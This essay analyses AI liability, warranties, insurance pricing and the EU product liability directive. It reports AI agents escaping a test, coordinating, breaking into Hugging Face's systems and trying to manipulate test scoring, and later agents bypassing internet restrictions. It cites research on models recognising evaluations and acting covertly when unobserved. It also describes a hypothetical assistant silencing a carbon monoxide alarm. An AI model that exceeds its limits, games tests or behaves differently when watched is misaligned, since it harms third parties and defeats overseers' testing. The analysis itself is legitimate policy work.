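Suppose a customer pays $200,000 a year for a model, and a failure would cost that customer $5m. Model A has a 0.1% chance of failing each year, and model B has a 1% chance. Without a liability cap, the vendor would expect to pay $5,000 a year if it supplied A and $50,000 if it supplied B. With liability capped at one year's fees, it would expect to pay $200 or $2,000. The cap cuts the difference by 96%, from $45,000 to $1,800, and removes most of the vendor's reason to supply A.

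Companies that build agents on top of these models often have to promise their customers more than their model suppliers promise them. Armilla's *Your AI product passed technical due diligence* reports that large buyers are making AI insurance a condition of purchase. It also advises vendors to check whether their ordinary technology insurance excludes contractual guarantees and indemnities. Armilla sells cover for this gap, so it benefits if vendors worry about it, but the risk is real for a small firm. One that had promised a customer $5m might recover only $200,000 from its model supplier and have to pay the rest itself.

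### When a warranty is evidence of quality

The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) lists customer trust and standing out from competitors among the reasons to offer an AI warranty. Michael Spence gave a reason this can work in *Consumer Misperceptions, Product Failure and Producer Liability* (1977). He argued that a guarantee costs a seller less if its product rarely fails, so buyers can treat a generous guarantee as evidence of reliability.

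Sanford Grossman argued in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) that if guarantees are cheap to write and enforce, the seller with the best product will offer one. The seller with the next best product will follow, so that buyers don't confuse it with worse ones, and so on down the market. Buyers can then assume that any seller who refuses to offer a guarantee has a product of the lowest quality.

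Suppose two companies sell agents that process invoices, and each can promise to pay $100,000 if its agent fails. One agent fails in 2% of years and the other in 20%, so the promise costs the first seller $2,000 a year on average and the second $20,000. If buyers will pay an extra $10,000 a year for a guaranteed agent, only the seller of the more reliable agent gains by offering the guarantee.

The same promise would cost the seller of model A $100 a year and the seller of model B $1,000. Both would offer it, so buyers could not use it to tell which model was more reliable. The promised payment would have to exceed $1m to deter the seller of B, who would expect to pay out 1% of it and receives $10,000 from buyers for the guarantee. It would also have to stay below $10m, or the seller of A would lose money too. A refund of the licence fee is usually far too small to deter the seller of B.

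Even a payment of that size may not distinguish the two sellers if buyers struggle to prove that the model was at fault. If a buyer could prove it after only one failure in ten, the seller of B would gain from offering any guarantee of less than $10m. Disputes over fault are likely, because an agent's mistake can involve the model, the software around it, the customer's instructions and a stranger's hidden prompt.

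The seller must also still be in business and able to pay when a claim arrives. If the chance of failure is 1% a year, a judgment-proof startup with $500,000 that promised $5m would expect to lose only $5,000 a year on a guarantee that brings in $10,000. Founders who expect to close or sell the company within three years have little reason to worry about a failure in the fifth. One fault can also affect every customer at once, so a seller able to pay $1m to one customer might be unable to pay $1m each to 200 customers in the same week.

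An insurer can back the guarantee with enough money, but the guarantee is then only as informative as the premium. If the insurer charges both sellers the same premium, the seller of B can offer the same guarantee at the same cost. On Armilla's website, the chief executive of Private AI, which sells software that removes personal details from data, credits its warranty with speeding up sales talks. This suggests that warranties reassure buyers, but doesn't show that products with warranties fail less often.

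### Pricing an invented policy

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, Trout and colleagues set out a formula for pricing AI agents. Four of the listed authors, including Trout, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells this kind of insurance and would benefit if insurers relied more on standards like its own. The report discloses the conflict, though its disclaimer counts three employees. Its formula is:

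*premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)*

Severity is the average cost of an incident, and exposure is how much the customer uses the agent. The system and sector factors adjust for the agent's design and the customer's line of business. The accumulation factor is an extra charge for the chance that many customers will claim at once. Suppose a lender has an agent that handles 2 million customer conversations a year. The values in the table are invented.

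| Term | Value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 2 million conversations a year | |
| Probability | 1 costly mistake in 100,000 conversations | 20 mistakes a year |
| Severity | $5,000 per mistake | $100,000 |
| System | 0.8, for good safeguards | $80,000 |
| Sector | 1.5, for lending | $120,000 |
| Accumulation | 1.25 | $150,000 |
| Profit margin | 25% | $200,000 |

If the lender had weak safeguards and a system factor of 1.2, the premium would be $300,000. Saving $100,000 a year could justify hiring someone to review risky decisions. The lender would also know the price before it chose its safeguards, so the price could affect that choice.

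Probability is the hardest term to estimate, because past claims are few and concern models that customers have since replaced. Trout and colleagues would estimate it with performance evaluations, which simulate realistic conversations and count the failures. For severity, they would use the known costs of similar human errors and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system do damage. Ideally, they would measure exposure from the model provider's usage records. Otherwise, a firm that occasionally summarises documents might pay the same premium as a firm of the same size that runs many agents.

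An insurer using the formula could easily count the benefit of an agent's safeguards twice. If it tests the agent with all its safeguards switched on, the measured failure rate already includes their benefit, and a system factor of 0.8 would count it again. The worst result that red teaming finds is only a minimum for the worst that could happen, because a criminal with more time may find something worse. Trout and colleagues write instead that red teaming bounds the upper end of severity.

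There is some evidence that ordinary failures are becoming rarer. In an index compiled by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, incidents per unit of use appear to have fallen by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, although, according to the report, the data are too noisy to support strong conclusions. Over much the same period, the worst incidents became more serious. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and by 2025 families were suing AI companies over deaths.

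The invented policy shows why a falling average is not enough. Suppose the lender's agent also has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a $100m disaster in each conversation. The chance of a disaster is then 0.2% a year, and the expected annual loss is $200,000, twice that from all the ordinary mistakes. With the same factors and profit margin, full cover for the disaster would add $400,000 to the premium.

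If the policy limit were $5m, covering the disaster would add only $20,000. A model with a tenth of the risk would save the lender $360,000 a year under full cover, but $18,000 under the limit. Even the smaller saving depends on the insurer being able to tell that one model has a tenth of the other's risk.

### What tests can establish

If an agent fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p*, this chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. An insurer that wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p* therefore needs about 3/*p* trials without a failure. For a rate of one in a million, it needs about three million trials. If one trial fails, it needs about 4.7 million in total, with no other failures.

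Even if all 5,835 of ElevenLabs' tests had found no failures and had been independent samples of ordinary use, they would show only that the failure rate was probably below about one in 1,900. That would still allow about 1,000 failures in 2 million conversations. The tests were adversarial, so passing them is more impressive than handling ordinary conversations, but an insurer can't turn the result into a yearly probability without knowing how often real attackers try the same things.

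For the hypothetical lender, showing that costly mistakes occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations would take 300,000 trials without a costly mistake. Showing that the disaster occurred in fewer than one in a billion would take three billion trials without a disaster. Short conversations may be cheap enough to test in large numbers. At one cent each, three million would cost $30,000. But three million long agent tasks, at $5 each to run and check, would cost $15m.

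The trials also have to resemble real use. A tester who reworded each of 100 requests 30,000 times would have three million results but learn little about other kinds of requests.

Researchers are looking for ways to learn about rare behaviour from smaller samples. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful answer, instead of just recording whether it did. For some answers, they could calculate this from the probability the model assigns to each successive piece of text, even when the chance was far too small to observe directly. They found that the highest probability in a sample of prompts rises in a regular way as the sample grows, and they used this pattern to forecast the risk from up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. They studied behaviours including help with dangerous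 chemicals and attempts to gain power.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton tried two other approaches on small models. One searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects the estimate for oversampling those inputs. The other extrapolates from the model's internal activity. Both beat simple random sampling, and the search method did better than extrapolation.

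Extending test results a thousandfold would be valuable to an insurer, because a few thousand tests could then inform an estimate about several million conversations. But the estimate would be a forecast, without the guarantee that three million clean trials provide. It also assumes that customers' prompts resemble the test prompts and that the pattern continues. If a model behaves dangerously only under a particular combination of circumstances, and no test prompt comes close to that combination, there may be no trend to extend.

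Models can also recognise some tests. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Given a random example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models, would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. The models tested did worse than people but much better than chance.

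*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found causal evidence that models were less likely to act covertly when their written reasoning identified the situation as a test. Running more tests does not correct for this. If a model is safe whenever it recognises a test but dangerous in a few real situations, an insurer could run three million recognisable tests without a failure and still know nothing about those situations.

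Records of real use avoid the recognition problem. If someone checked 2 million real conversations handled by the lender's agent and found no serious failure, the insurer could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 1.5 in a million, provided the agent and its customers didn't change. Trout and colleagues suggest that model providers could share data on how often their safety filters block a customer's requests and which model versions the customer uses. This would help insurers price common failures, but for rare ones they would still be in the position of the buyer who has used model B for five years without seeing it fail.

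### Excluding the underlying model

Most agents run on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company trained. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures of this model, including hallucinations, outages and defects.

The exclusion is meant to protect insurers from correlated losses. An insurer with 1,000 policies like the lender's would collect $200m a year in premiums. If each policy had a $5m limit and a defect in one model led to a full claim on every policy, the insurer would owe $5bn, or 25 years of premiums. That would bankrupt a mid-sized insurer, and no individual customer could have prevented the defect.

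But the exclusion also removes the charge for choosing a riskier model. Suppose $60,000 of the lender's $100,000 in expected ordinary losses comes from the foundation model's false statements, and $40,000 from the lender's own mistakes, such as giving the agent access to the wrong files. With the other factors unchanged, the exclusion would cut the premium from $200,000 to $80,000. The lender could still lower its premium by improving its safeguards, but the premium would be the same whether it chose model A or model B.

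AIUC-1, the standard that supports the insurance, has a similar limit because it doesn't include controls for upstream model providers. A certificate can show that a business has tested and restricted its agent, but the standard requires nothing of the company that trained the model.

The exclusion may also be hard to apply. If the foundation model generates a false interest rate and the lender's filter misses it, both have contributed to the loss. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that without good technical logs, it is often impossible to tell a model's error from a customer's mistake in setting up the agent. An insurer that adopted the exclusion without requiring logs would still have to argue over the cause when someone made a claim.

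The exclusion also seems broader than its purpose requires. A false statement to one borrower is not a correlated loss, and Armilla already advertises cover for hallucinations. An insurer could pay for isolated errors like this and exclude only defects that affect many customers at once. It could then charge more for a model that makes more ordinary mistakes, as Munich Re does. Customers would have some reason to choose a more reliable model, but their premiums would not fall if they chose one less likely to cause a disaster.

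Trout and colleagues think insurance should cover catastrophic AI risks, at a separate price and perhaps through a separate pool. Until such cover exists, a business that follows their advice would be uninsured against a disaster caused by the model. It could recover little more than a year's fees under a standard vendor contract.

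## The European Union's strict product liability for software

An AI vendor can use its contract to limit what a business customer recovers from it, but not what an injured consumer in the European Union recovers. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for certain harms from defective products even if they were careful, and no contract can limit that liability. It replaces a 1985 directive that left it unclear whether software counted as a product. The new directive explicitly includes software, and its recitals, the explanatory notes at the front, add that this includes AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud.

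### Which countries have adopted it

The directive covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 made the start date one day earlier, and some law firms still give the original date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless someone substantially modifies them. According to the recitals, an AI system's own continuous learning can amount to such a modification. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that an update may therefore bring an older product under the new law.

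A directive binds governments, so a consumer generally can't rely on it against a company until her country has put it into national law. Four of the 27 member states had probably done so by the end of October. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania in August, and Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). A week later, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) still listed only Hungary and Croatia, but Reed Smith gives the number and date of the Lithuanian act.

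Other member states will be late. *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026), a notice from the Swedish parliament, gives 1 January 2027 as the proposed starting date for Sweden's new product liability law. Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

### Maria's claim

Suppose a startup sells a home assistant that runs the heating, locks and alarms in a house. The startup built it on a general-purpose model from a frontier developer. Maria tells the assistant to keep the house warm and let nothing wake the baby. That night a power cut resets the boiler, a sensor fails and the carbon monoxide alarm goes off. The assistant silences the alarm and restarts the boiler. Maria goes to hospital with carbon monoxide poisoning, and a burst pipe floods her study. Neither company had seen the assistant do anything like this in testing.

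Maria can claim because the directive gives a right to compensation to any "natural person", meaning a human being. If her health insurer has paid her bills, it can take over that part of her claim. National law may also let an organisation sue on behalf of many victims.

Maria can sue the startup as the assistant's manufacturer. She can also sue the frontier developer if a defect in its model made the assistant defective. Each can be liable for the whole sum, so it may not matter that the startup has little money. If the developer is outside the EU, she can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. If no responsible company in the EU can be found, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month. The same can apply to an online marketplace that appears to be the seller.

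Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside any commercial activity. If the startup had used a model that volunteers had published in this way, Maria could sue the startup but not the volunteers.

The startup might pay Maria and then try to recover the money from the developer. Their contract may limit the amount it recovers to about a year's fees, because the directive's ban on such limits protects only the injured person.

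Some of the losses from that night count and others don't.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Maria's medical costs and lost income | Yes |
| Her pain and suffering | If national law compensates it |
| A flooded laptop that she used for work and leisure | Yes |
| A flooded printer that she used only for work | No |
| Family photographs stored on the laptop | Yes, including the cost of restoring them |
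| Her business accounts stored on the laptop | No |
| A contract that her employer lost while she was ill | No |

### Proving that the assistant was defective

A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or the safety that the law requires. The court asks what the public at large may expect, so neither Maria's own optimism nor a warning that the assistant "can make mistakes" determines whether the product is defective. The court also considers foreseeable misuse, cybersecurity and the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product, for example because it can still send updates, the court judges the product's safety as of when that control ended rather than the day of sale.

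According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. The startup therefore can't defend itself simply by showing that the assistant had never silenced an alarm before.

But Maria has to show that the assistant fell below the level of safety that the public may expect. A product isn't defective just because a better one exists, so she wouldn't win merely by showing that the developer supplied model B when it could have supplied the safer model A.

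The companies hold most of the evidence. Once Maria has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order them to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. They may have to compile new documents. Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act* lists design records, testing materials and monitoring data among the evidence a German court could demand.

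Germany's final act also lets courts order disclosure from third parties, so Maria might obtain the developer's test records even if she sued only the startup. A court can protect trade secrets by having an independent expert examine source code or training data before the other side sees anything.

Maria normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A court will presume the defect, however, in any of three situations:

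- the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, which includes lacking a log that the law requires
- the damage comes from an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use, such as a glass bottle exploding

If an assistant turns off a carbon monoxide alarm while the gas is building up, that might well count as an obvious malfunction. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.

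If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, Maria can instead show only that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of her injury, without explaining how the model works. Finland and Sweden have drafted versions of this rule without the word "excessive", although Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows this. The companies can try to rebut any of these presumptions, but Maria has a good chance of getting past this stage.

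### The defence for defects nobody could have found

The companies could try to escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but the directive largely rules out this defense for software. A manufacturer can't use it if the defect lies in software or updates within its control, or in the lack of an update needed for safety.

That restriction doesn't apply to the development risk defence, a separate exemption. Under Article 11(1)(e), a company isn't liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge "was not such that the defectiveness could be discovered". This could excuse a company whose model failed because of a dangerous disposition that no test had revealed.

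The developer has to prove the defence, and the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the developer itself knew. If a published testing method would have revealed the fault, the developer loses the defence even if none of its engineers had read about that method. A developer therefore gains nothing in court by testing less than its competitors. Defendants rarely won with the equivalent defence under the 1985 directive.

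The date at which a court measures knowledge also matters. Suppose the startup released the assistant in 2027, someone published a test in 2028 that would have exposed the fault, and Maria was poisoned in 2029. The startup could still have updated the assistant, so it still controlled the product. Article 11 refers to knowledge when the product went on sale "or" during the period of control, and courts will have to decide which date applies. A defendant might argue that the "or" lets it choose the earlier one. One recital mentions only the period of control, which supports Maria's view that a manufacturer has to keep up with the science, but another mentions both, as Article 11 does.

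They will also have to decide what must have been impossible to discover. Eversheds Sutherland describes the test as specific to the product and defect in question. On that view, the developer would argue that nobody could have known that a power cut, a failed sensor and an instruction about a sleeping baby would together lead the assistant to silence an alarm. Maria would answer that everyone in the industry knew that models sometimes behave dangerously in situations they were not tested in.

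Courts have disagreed on a similar question in cases about infected blood. In 1999 an Amsterdam court accepted the defence for blood carrying HIV that screening had missed. In 2001 the English High Court rejected it for blood carrying hepatitis C. Doctors already knew that some donated blood transmitted the disease, and the judge held that once a risk is known, the defence fails even if nobody can tell which bags are infected.

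If courts took the English approach to AI, the defence would weaken as a type of failure became better known, even if no test could catch the particular instance. But the comparison with blood is inexact, because an infected bag differs from the other bags, whereas every copy of a model has the same hidden disposition. A court might think the model is closer to a drug with an unknown side effect, which is the sort of case the defence was written for.

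Maria could also argue that enough testing would have revealed the failure. The directive refers to knowledge and doesn't mention cost. Showing that a failure is rarer than one in a billion takes three billion clean trials, which would cost $30m at one cent each. A developer that could have found the fault by spending that much can't easily claim that scientific knowledge was insufficient to discover it.

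The developer's best answer is that the trials would have had to include the circumstances that trigger the fault, and nobody knew what those were. If the model also behaved well whenever it recognised a test, repeating the same tests would not have exposed the problem. The defence is therefore most promising in the cases that worry people most, where both ordinary use and careful testing miss the danger. A clean record could help the developer of model B argue that nobody could have found the fault, even if that record gives buyers almost no information.

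### Countries can remove the defence

Article 18 lets a member state keep an existing rule that holds companies liable even for undiscoverable defects. A state can also introduce a new rule of this kind, but only for specific categories of product, and only if the rule is proportionate and serves a public interest. It must notify the European Commission and wait up to six months for a non-binding opinion.

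Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether. Hungary limits it for medicines that patients use as instructed, and Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering. None of these exceptions is specific to AI. A government could try to remove the defence for a category such as AI systems that control household equipment, but it would have to define the category carefully.

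Finland's rule has some effect on companies elsewhere, because a developer selling throughout the EU would have to pay Finnish victims of an undiscoverable defect. But Finland has just over 1% of the EU's population, so if the harm from a disaster were spread evenly, removing the defence there would add very little to the developer's expected costs.

### Losses outside the directive, and no duty to insure

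Many of the expensive mistakes that AI agents make fall outside the directive. It doesn't cover pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't follow from injury or damage to property or data. It doesn't cover discrimination or privacy breaches by themselves, and companies can't claim for their own losses. If an agent deleted a firm's customer database or sent its money to a fraudster, the firm would have to rely on its contract or other national law. An attack like NotPetya, which mainly harmed businesses, would produce few claims under the directive.

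The directive allows no financial cap on liability for the harms it covers, and it doesn't require anyone to buy insurance or set money aside. Japan also combined unlimited liability with limited funds before Fukushima, but it required a small amount of cover.

The directive lets member states set up compensation schemes for cases where the responsible company is insolvent, preferably without public money, but doesn't oblige them to. The German parliament has asked its government to examine a privately financed fund and compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers. These representatives may owe large sums on behalf of much bigger companies. A&O Shearman notes that the request isn't binding.

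The Commission must report on the availability of product liability insurance in its first evaluation, due by December 2030. The findings may help with later reforms, but the evaluation imposes no financial cost on developers for the models they are training now.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help victims whose claims fell outside product liability. Victims, including companies, would still have had to prove fault. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output.

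The proposal never became law. The Commission listed it for withdrawal in its February 2025 work programme because it foresaw no agreement. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, dates the formal withdrawal to the second half of 2025 and links it to a broader rethinking of regulation in Europe, prompted partly by US deregulation.

The proposal would have helped businesses with ordinary losses more than victims of a rare hidden failure. Fault is hardest to prove when tests gave no warning, and the presumption of causation would have helped victims only after they had proved it.

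Italy has since adopted some similar rules. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives anyone harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the liable party's insurer. The direct claim is useful only if the liable party has insurance that covers the loss.

### Is a chatbot a product in American courts?

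American product liability is mostly state law, and it has no definition of a product like the EU's that expressly includes software. The best-known ruling on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit a mother brought after her 14-year-old son, a user of the Character.AI app, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed, treating the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was no verdict on whether the design was defective. Courts in other states are free to disagree with the judge's ruling.

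European law also separates products from information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours when the author had meant minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The new directive's recitals still exclude information. A chatbot is a product, so if one gave the same advice, a court would have to decide whether the fault lay in the software or only in the information. Maria avoids this problem because her assistant operated a boiler and an alarm.

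### What the directive does to the choice between A and B

In the opening example, model B earns its developer $2m a year more than model A, and strict liability for the full $500m disaster makes B $4.5m a year more expensive. Under the directive, that extra expense is less than $4.5m, even for a developer that can pay everything it owes, because some of the loss will fall on businesses, which can't claim, and the development risk defence will sometimes succeed.

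Suppose half of the loss falls within the directive and the defence would fail in four cases out of five. B's extra liability is then $4.5m × 0.5 × 0.8, or $1.8m a year, and the developer keeps B. It would switch to A only if it expected to pay for more than about 44% of the loss. If the directive covered the whole loss, the developer would still keep B if it thought the defence had more than a 56% chance of succeeding. Other national laws might make the developer liable for some of the remaining loss, but usually only if a victim could prove fault.

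The defence moves the directive part of the way back towards negligence, though its standard is the best knowledge available anywhere, not what was reasonable for one company. The directive gives developers a strong reason to use existing methods to find failures, but much less reason to worry about failures those methods would miss.

Critics of strict liability can also argue that it will produce more claims without making defendants able to pay the largest ones. An increase in claims seems likely. Inside Privacy expects one, partly because the directive covers software, psychological harm and property damage of any value. DLA Piper's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that collective actions make coordinated claims in several countries more likely.

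More claims would give developers a reason to fix the faults behind them. A developer that faced 1,000 successful claims a year at $20,000 each, for example, would pay $20m a year. Member states must also publish final judgments from their higher courts, and the Commission will collect them in a public database, which insurers could use to price common failures.

The second half of the criticism is also right for many developers. If a disaster injured 10,000 people and each was owed $500,000, the total would be $5bn. A developer with $100m could pay only 2% of that, and less if smaller claims had already used some of its money. Maria's right to sue both companies helps if the startup is poor and the frontier developer is rich, but it adds little if the loss is too large for both.

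## The cover frontier developers lack after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped from a test and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI had never sold, so no customer had chosen it over a safer one. OpenAI also had enough money to pay for the damage, so it was not judgment-proof. The attack and its aftermath therefore give some evidence of how the prospect of liability affects a developer that can pay.

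### Who the attack harmed

OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports this estimate and METR's conclusion that the agents were trying to manipulate the test's scoring. METR also warned that some of the activity was not recorded.

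The agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The company said the only customer content they reached was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to hacking tests, and that other customers' models and data were unaffected. It still had to investigate the intrusion and repair its systems. In September the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93bn. The attack had evidently not ruined the company, though nobody knows what the price would have been without it.

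Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* describes a string of other cases since July in which leading developers' agents went beyond their limits. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but had publicly reported only 27 cases. The incidents he cites include some involving the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

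### The claims against OpenAI

Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100m of computing power and a full record of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). No settlement, judgment or insurance payment over the attack appears to have become public by early December.

Public officials acted sooner than the courts. In August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, and California served a subpoena at the end of the month.

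On 29 September a public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in a California court, seeking an injunction against further unauthorised access to other people's computers. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, notes that a recent California law stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own. The law doesn't create strict liability, and the group still alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the access knowingly or through wilful blindness. OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

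Bonta sued on 16 November, claiming that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's unfair competition law. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. This argument about carelessness may succeed against a company that was measuring its agents' ability to hack, but it would be much harder to make about a dangerous disposition that nobody had thought to test for.

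Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000. Counting each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face's investigators recovered would raise it to about $88m. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. Those profits would be hard to calculate for a research model that had no customers.

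OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Four days before California sued, nonprofits filed a broader suit asking a state court to freeze advanced AI development at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026).

### What changed OpenAI's choices

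OpenAI had already lost training time because of the incidents. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it said it had paused, for two weeks in August, some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got past its restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened.

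The company then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its set limits in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). By early December OpenAI was offering 6.2 models to other companies, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, so it may have lost only a few weeks of sales to the delay.

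Even a short delay is expensive at this scale. OpenAI has not published the cost of its delay, but its competitor Anthropic had revenue of $16.8bn in the third quarter of 2026. A company of that size would lose $112m if a late release reduced its revenue by 1% for two months. That is slightly more than Hugging Face asked for, and 280 times the penalty for 80 violations.

OpenAI's managers may well have had future claims in mind at the time of the August pause. It came before either California lawsuit, but after Hugging Face had made its demands and the attorneys general had written to the company. The September pause and the shelved release have a simpler explanation, because each followed new evidence that OpenAI could not keep its agents within bounds. OpenAI also had its reputation to protect, and politicians were discussing new rules. American reactor operators responded similarly to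 Three Mile Island, founding their own inspectorate even though the insurance claims had been small.

Before July, OpenAI already risked being sued if it broke into someone's computers, but this had not led it to isolate its tests well enough. It called the attack a "warning shot", and its largest known changes came afterwards. A court order might influence later training, but only after a failure had happened.

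### OpenAI's $300m of cover

In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had bought only about $300m of insurance for new AI risks. The company was considering self-insurance, paying claims out of roughly $60bn of investors' money, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic was already using its own funds towards a $1.5bn copyright settlement, five times OpenAI's reported cover.

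Insurers do not sell larger policies. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers could afford billions of dollars of cover and would buy it, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". In the same article, which Hindustan Times republished, insurers specialising in AI put the developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions. Those insurers stand to gain if developers worry about the shortage of cover, but Anthropic has now described the shortage in much the same terms.

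In the prospectus for its stock market listing, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warns investors that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The National Law Review also quotes Anthropic's warning that it may be unable to insure some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all". A prospectus partly protects a company against shareholder lawsuits, so the company has good reason to list every danger it can think of. But the warning about capacity is consistent with the cover OpenAI managed to buy.

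The company adds that its "contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient", according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A contract can limit what a customer recovers, but it can't bind a stranger whose computers an agent has entered. The customer could promise to reimburse the developer for strangers' claims, but in a large disaster that promise would be worth little unless the customer had the money to keep it.

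Another weakness of self-insurance is that when a developer pays claims from its general funds, no outsider quotes it a higher price for a riskier model. Unless the developer has posted a bond, it can also spend the money on chips before a claim arrives.

Even a small policy may have some effect, because insurers often test a system before they cover it. The venture capitalist David Sacks, who sits on a White House AI task force, has suggested a way to put personal pressure on executives. If a company reported a safety problem internally under the industry's voluntary agreement on controls, its insurer could sometimes use the report to deny directors and officers their liability cover. This would give executives more reason to fix known problems, but it might also give them more reason to prevent such reports.

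### What the largest developers could pay

In 2025 Trout estimated that a $20bn liability could ruin a frontier developer. That figure is now out of date for Anthropic. By 30 June 2026 the company had $112.4bn in cash and $19.3bn in short-term investments. It had raised $141.1bn, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out how little of its capital it had spent. A $20bn judgment would take about 15% of its combined $131.7bn in cash and short-term investments.

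The table compares Anthropic's funds with the $100m held by the small developer in the opening example. It shows what share of the damages each could pay if it had no other debts.

| Damages owed | Developer with $131.7bn | Developer with $100m |
|---|---|---|
| $100m, the value of the computing power Hugging Face wanted | All | All |
| $1.5bn, Anthropic's copyright settlement | All | 6.7% |
| $20bn, Trout's estimate of a ruinous liability | All | 0.5% |
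| $200bn, roughly where Trout doubts a higher cap would add care | 66% | 0.05% |
| $1tn | 13% | 0.01% |

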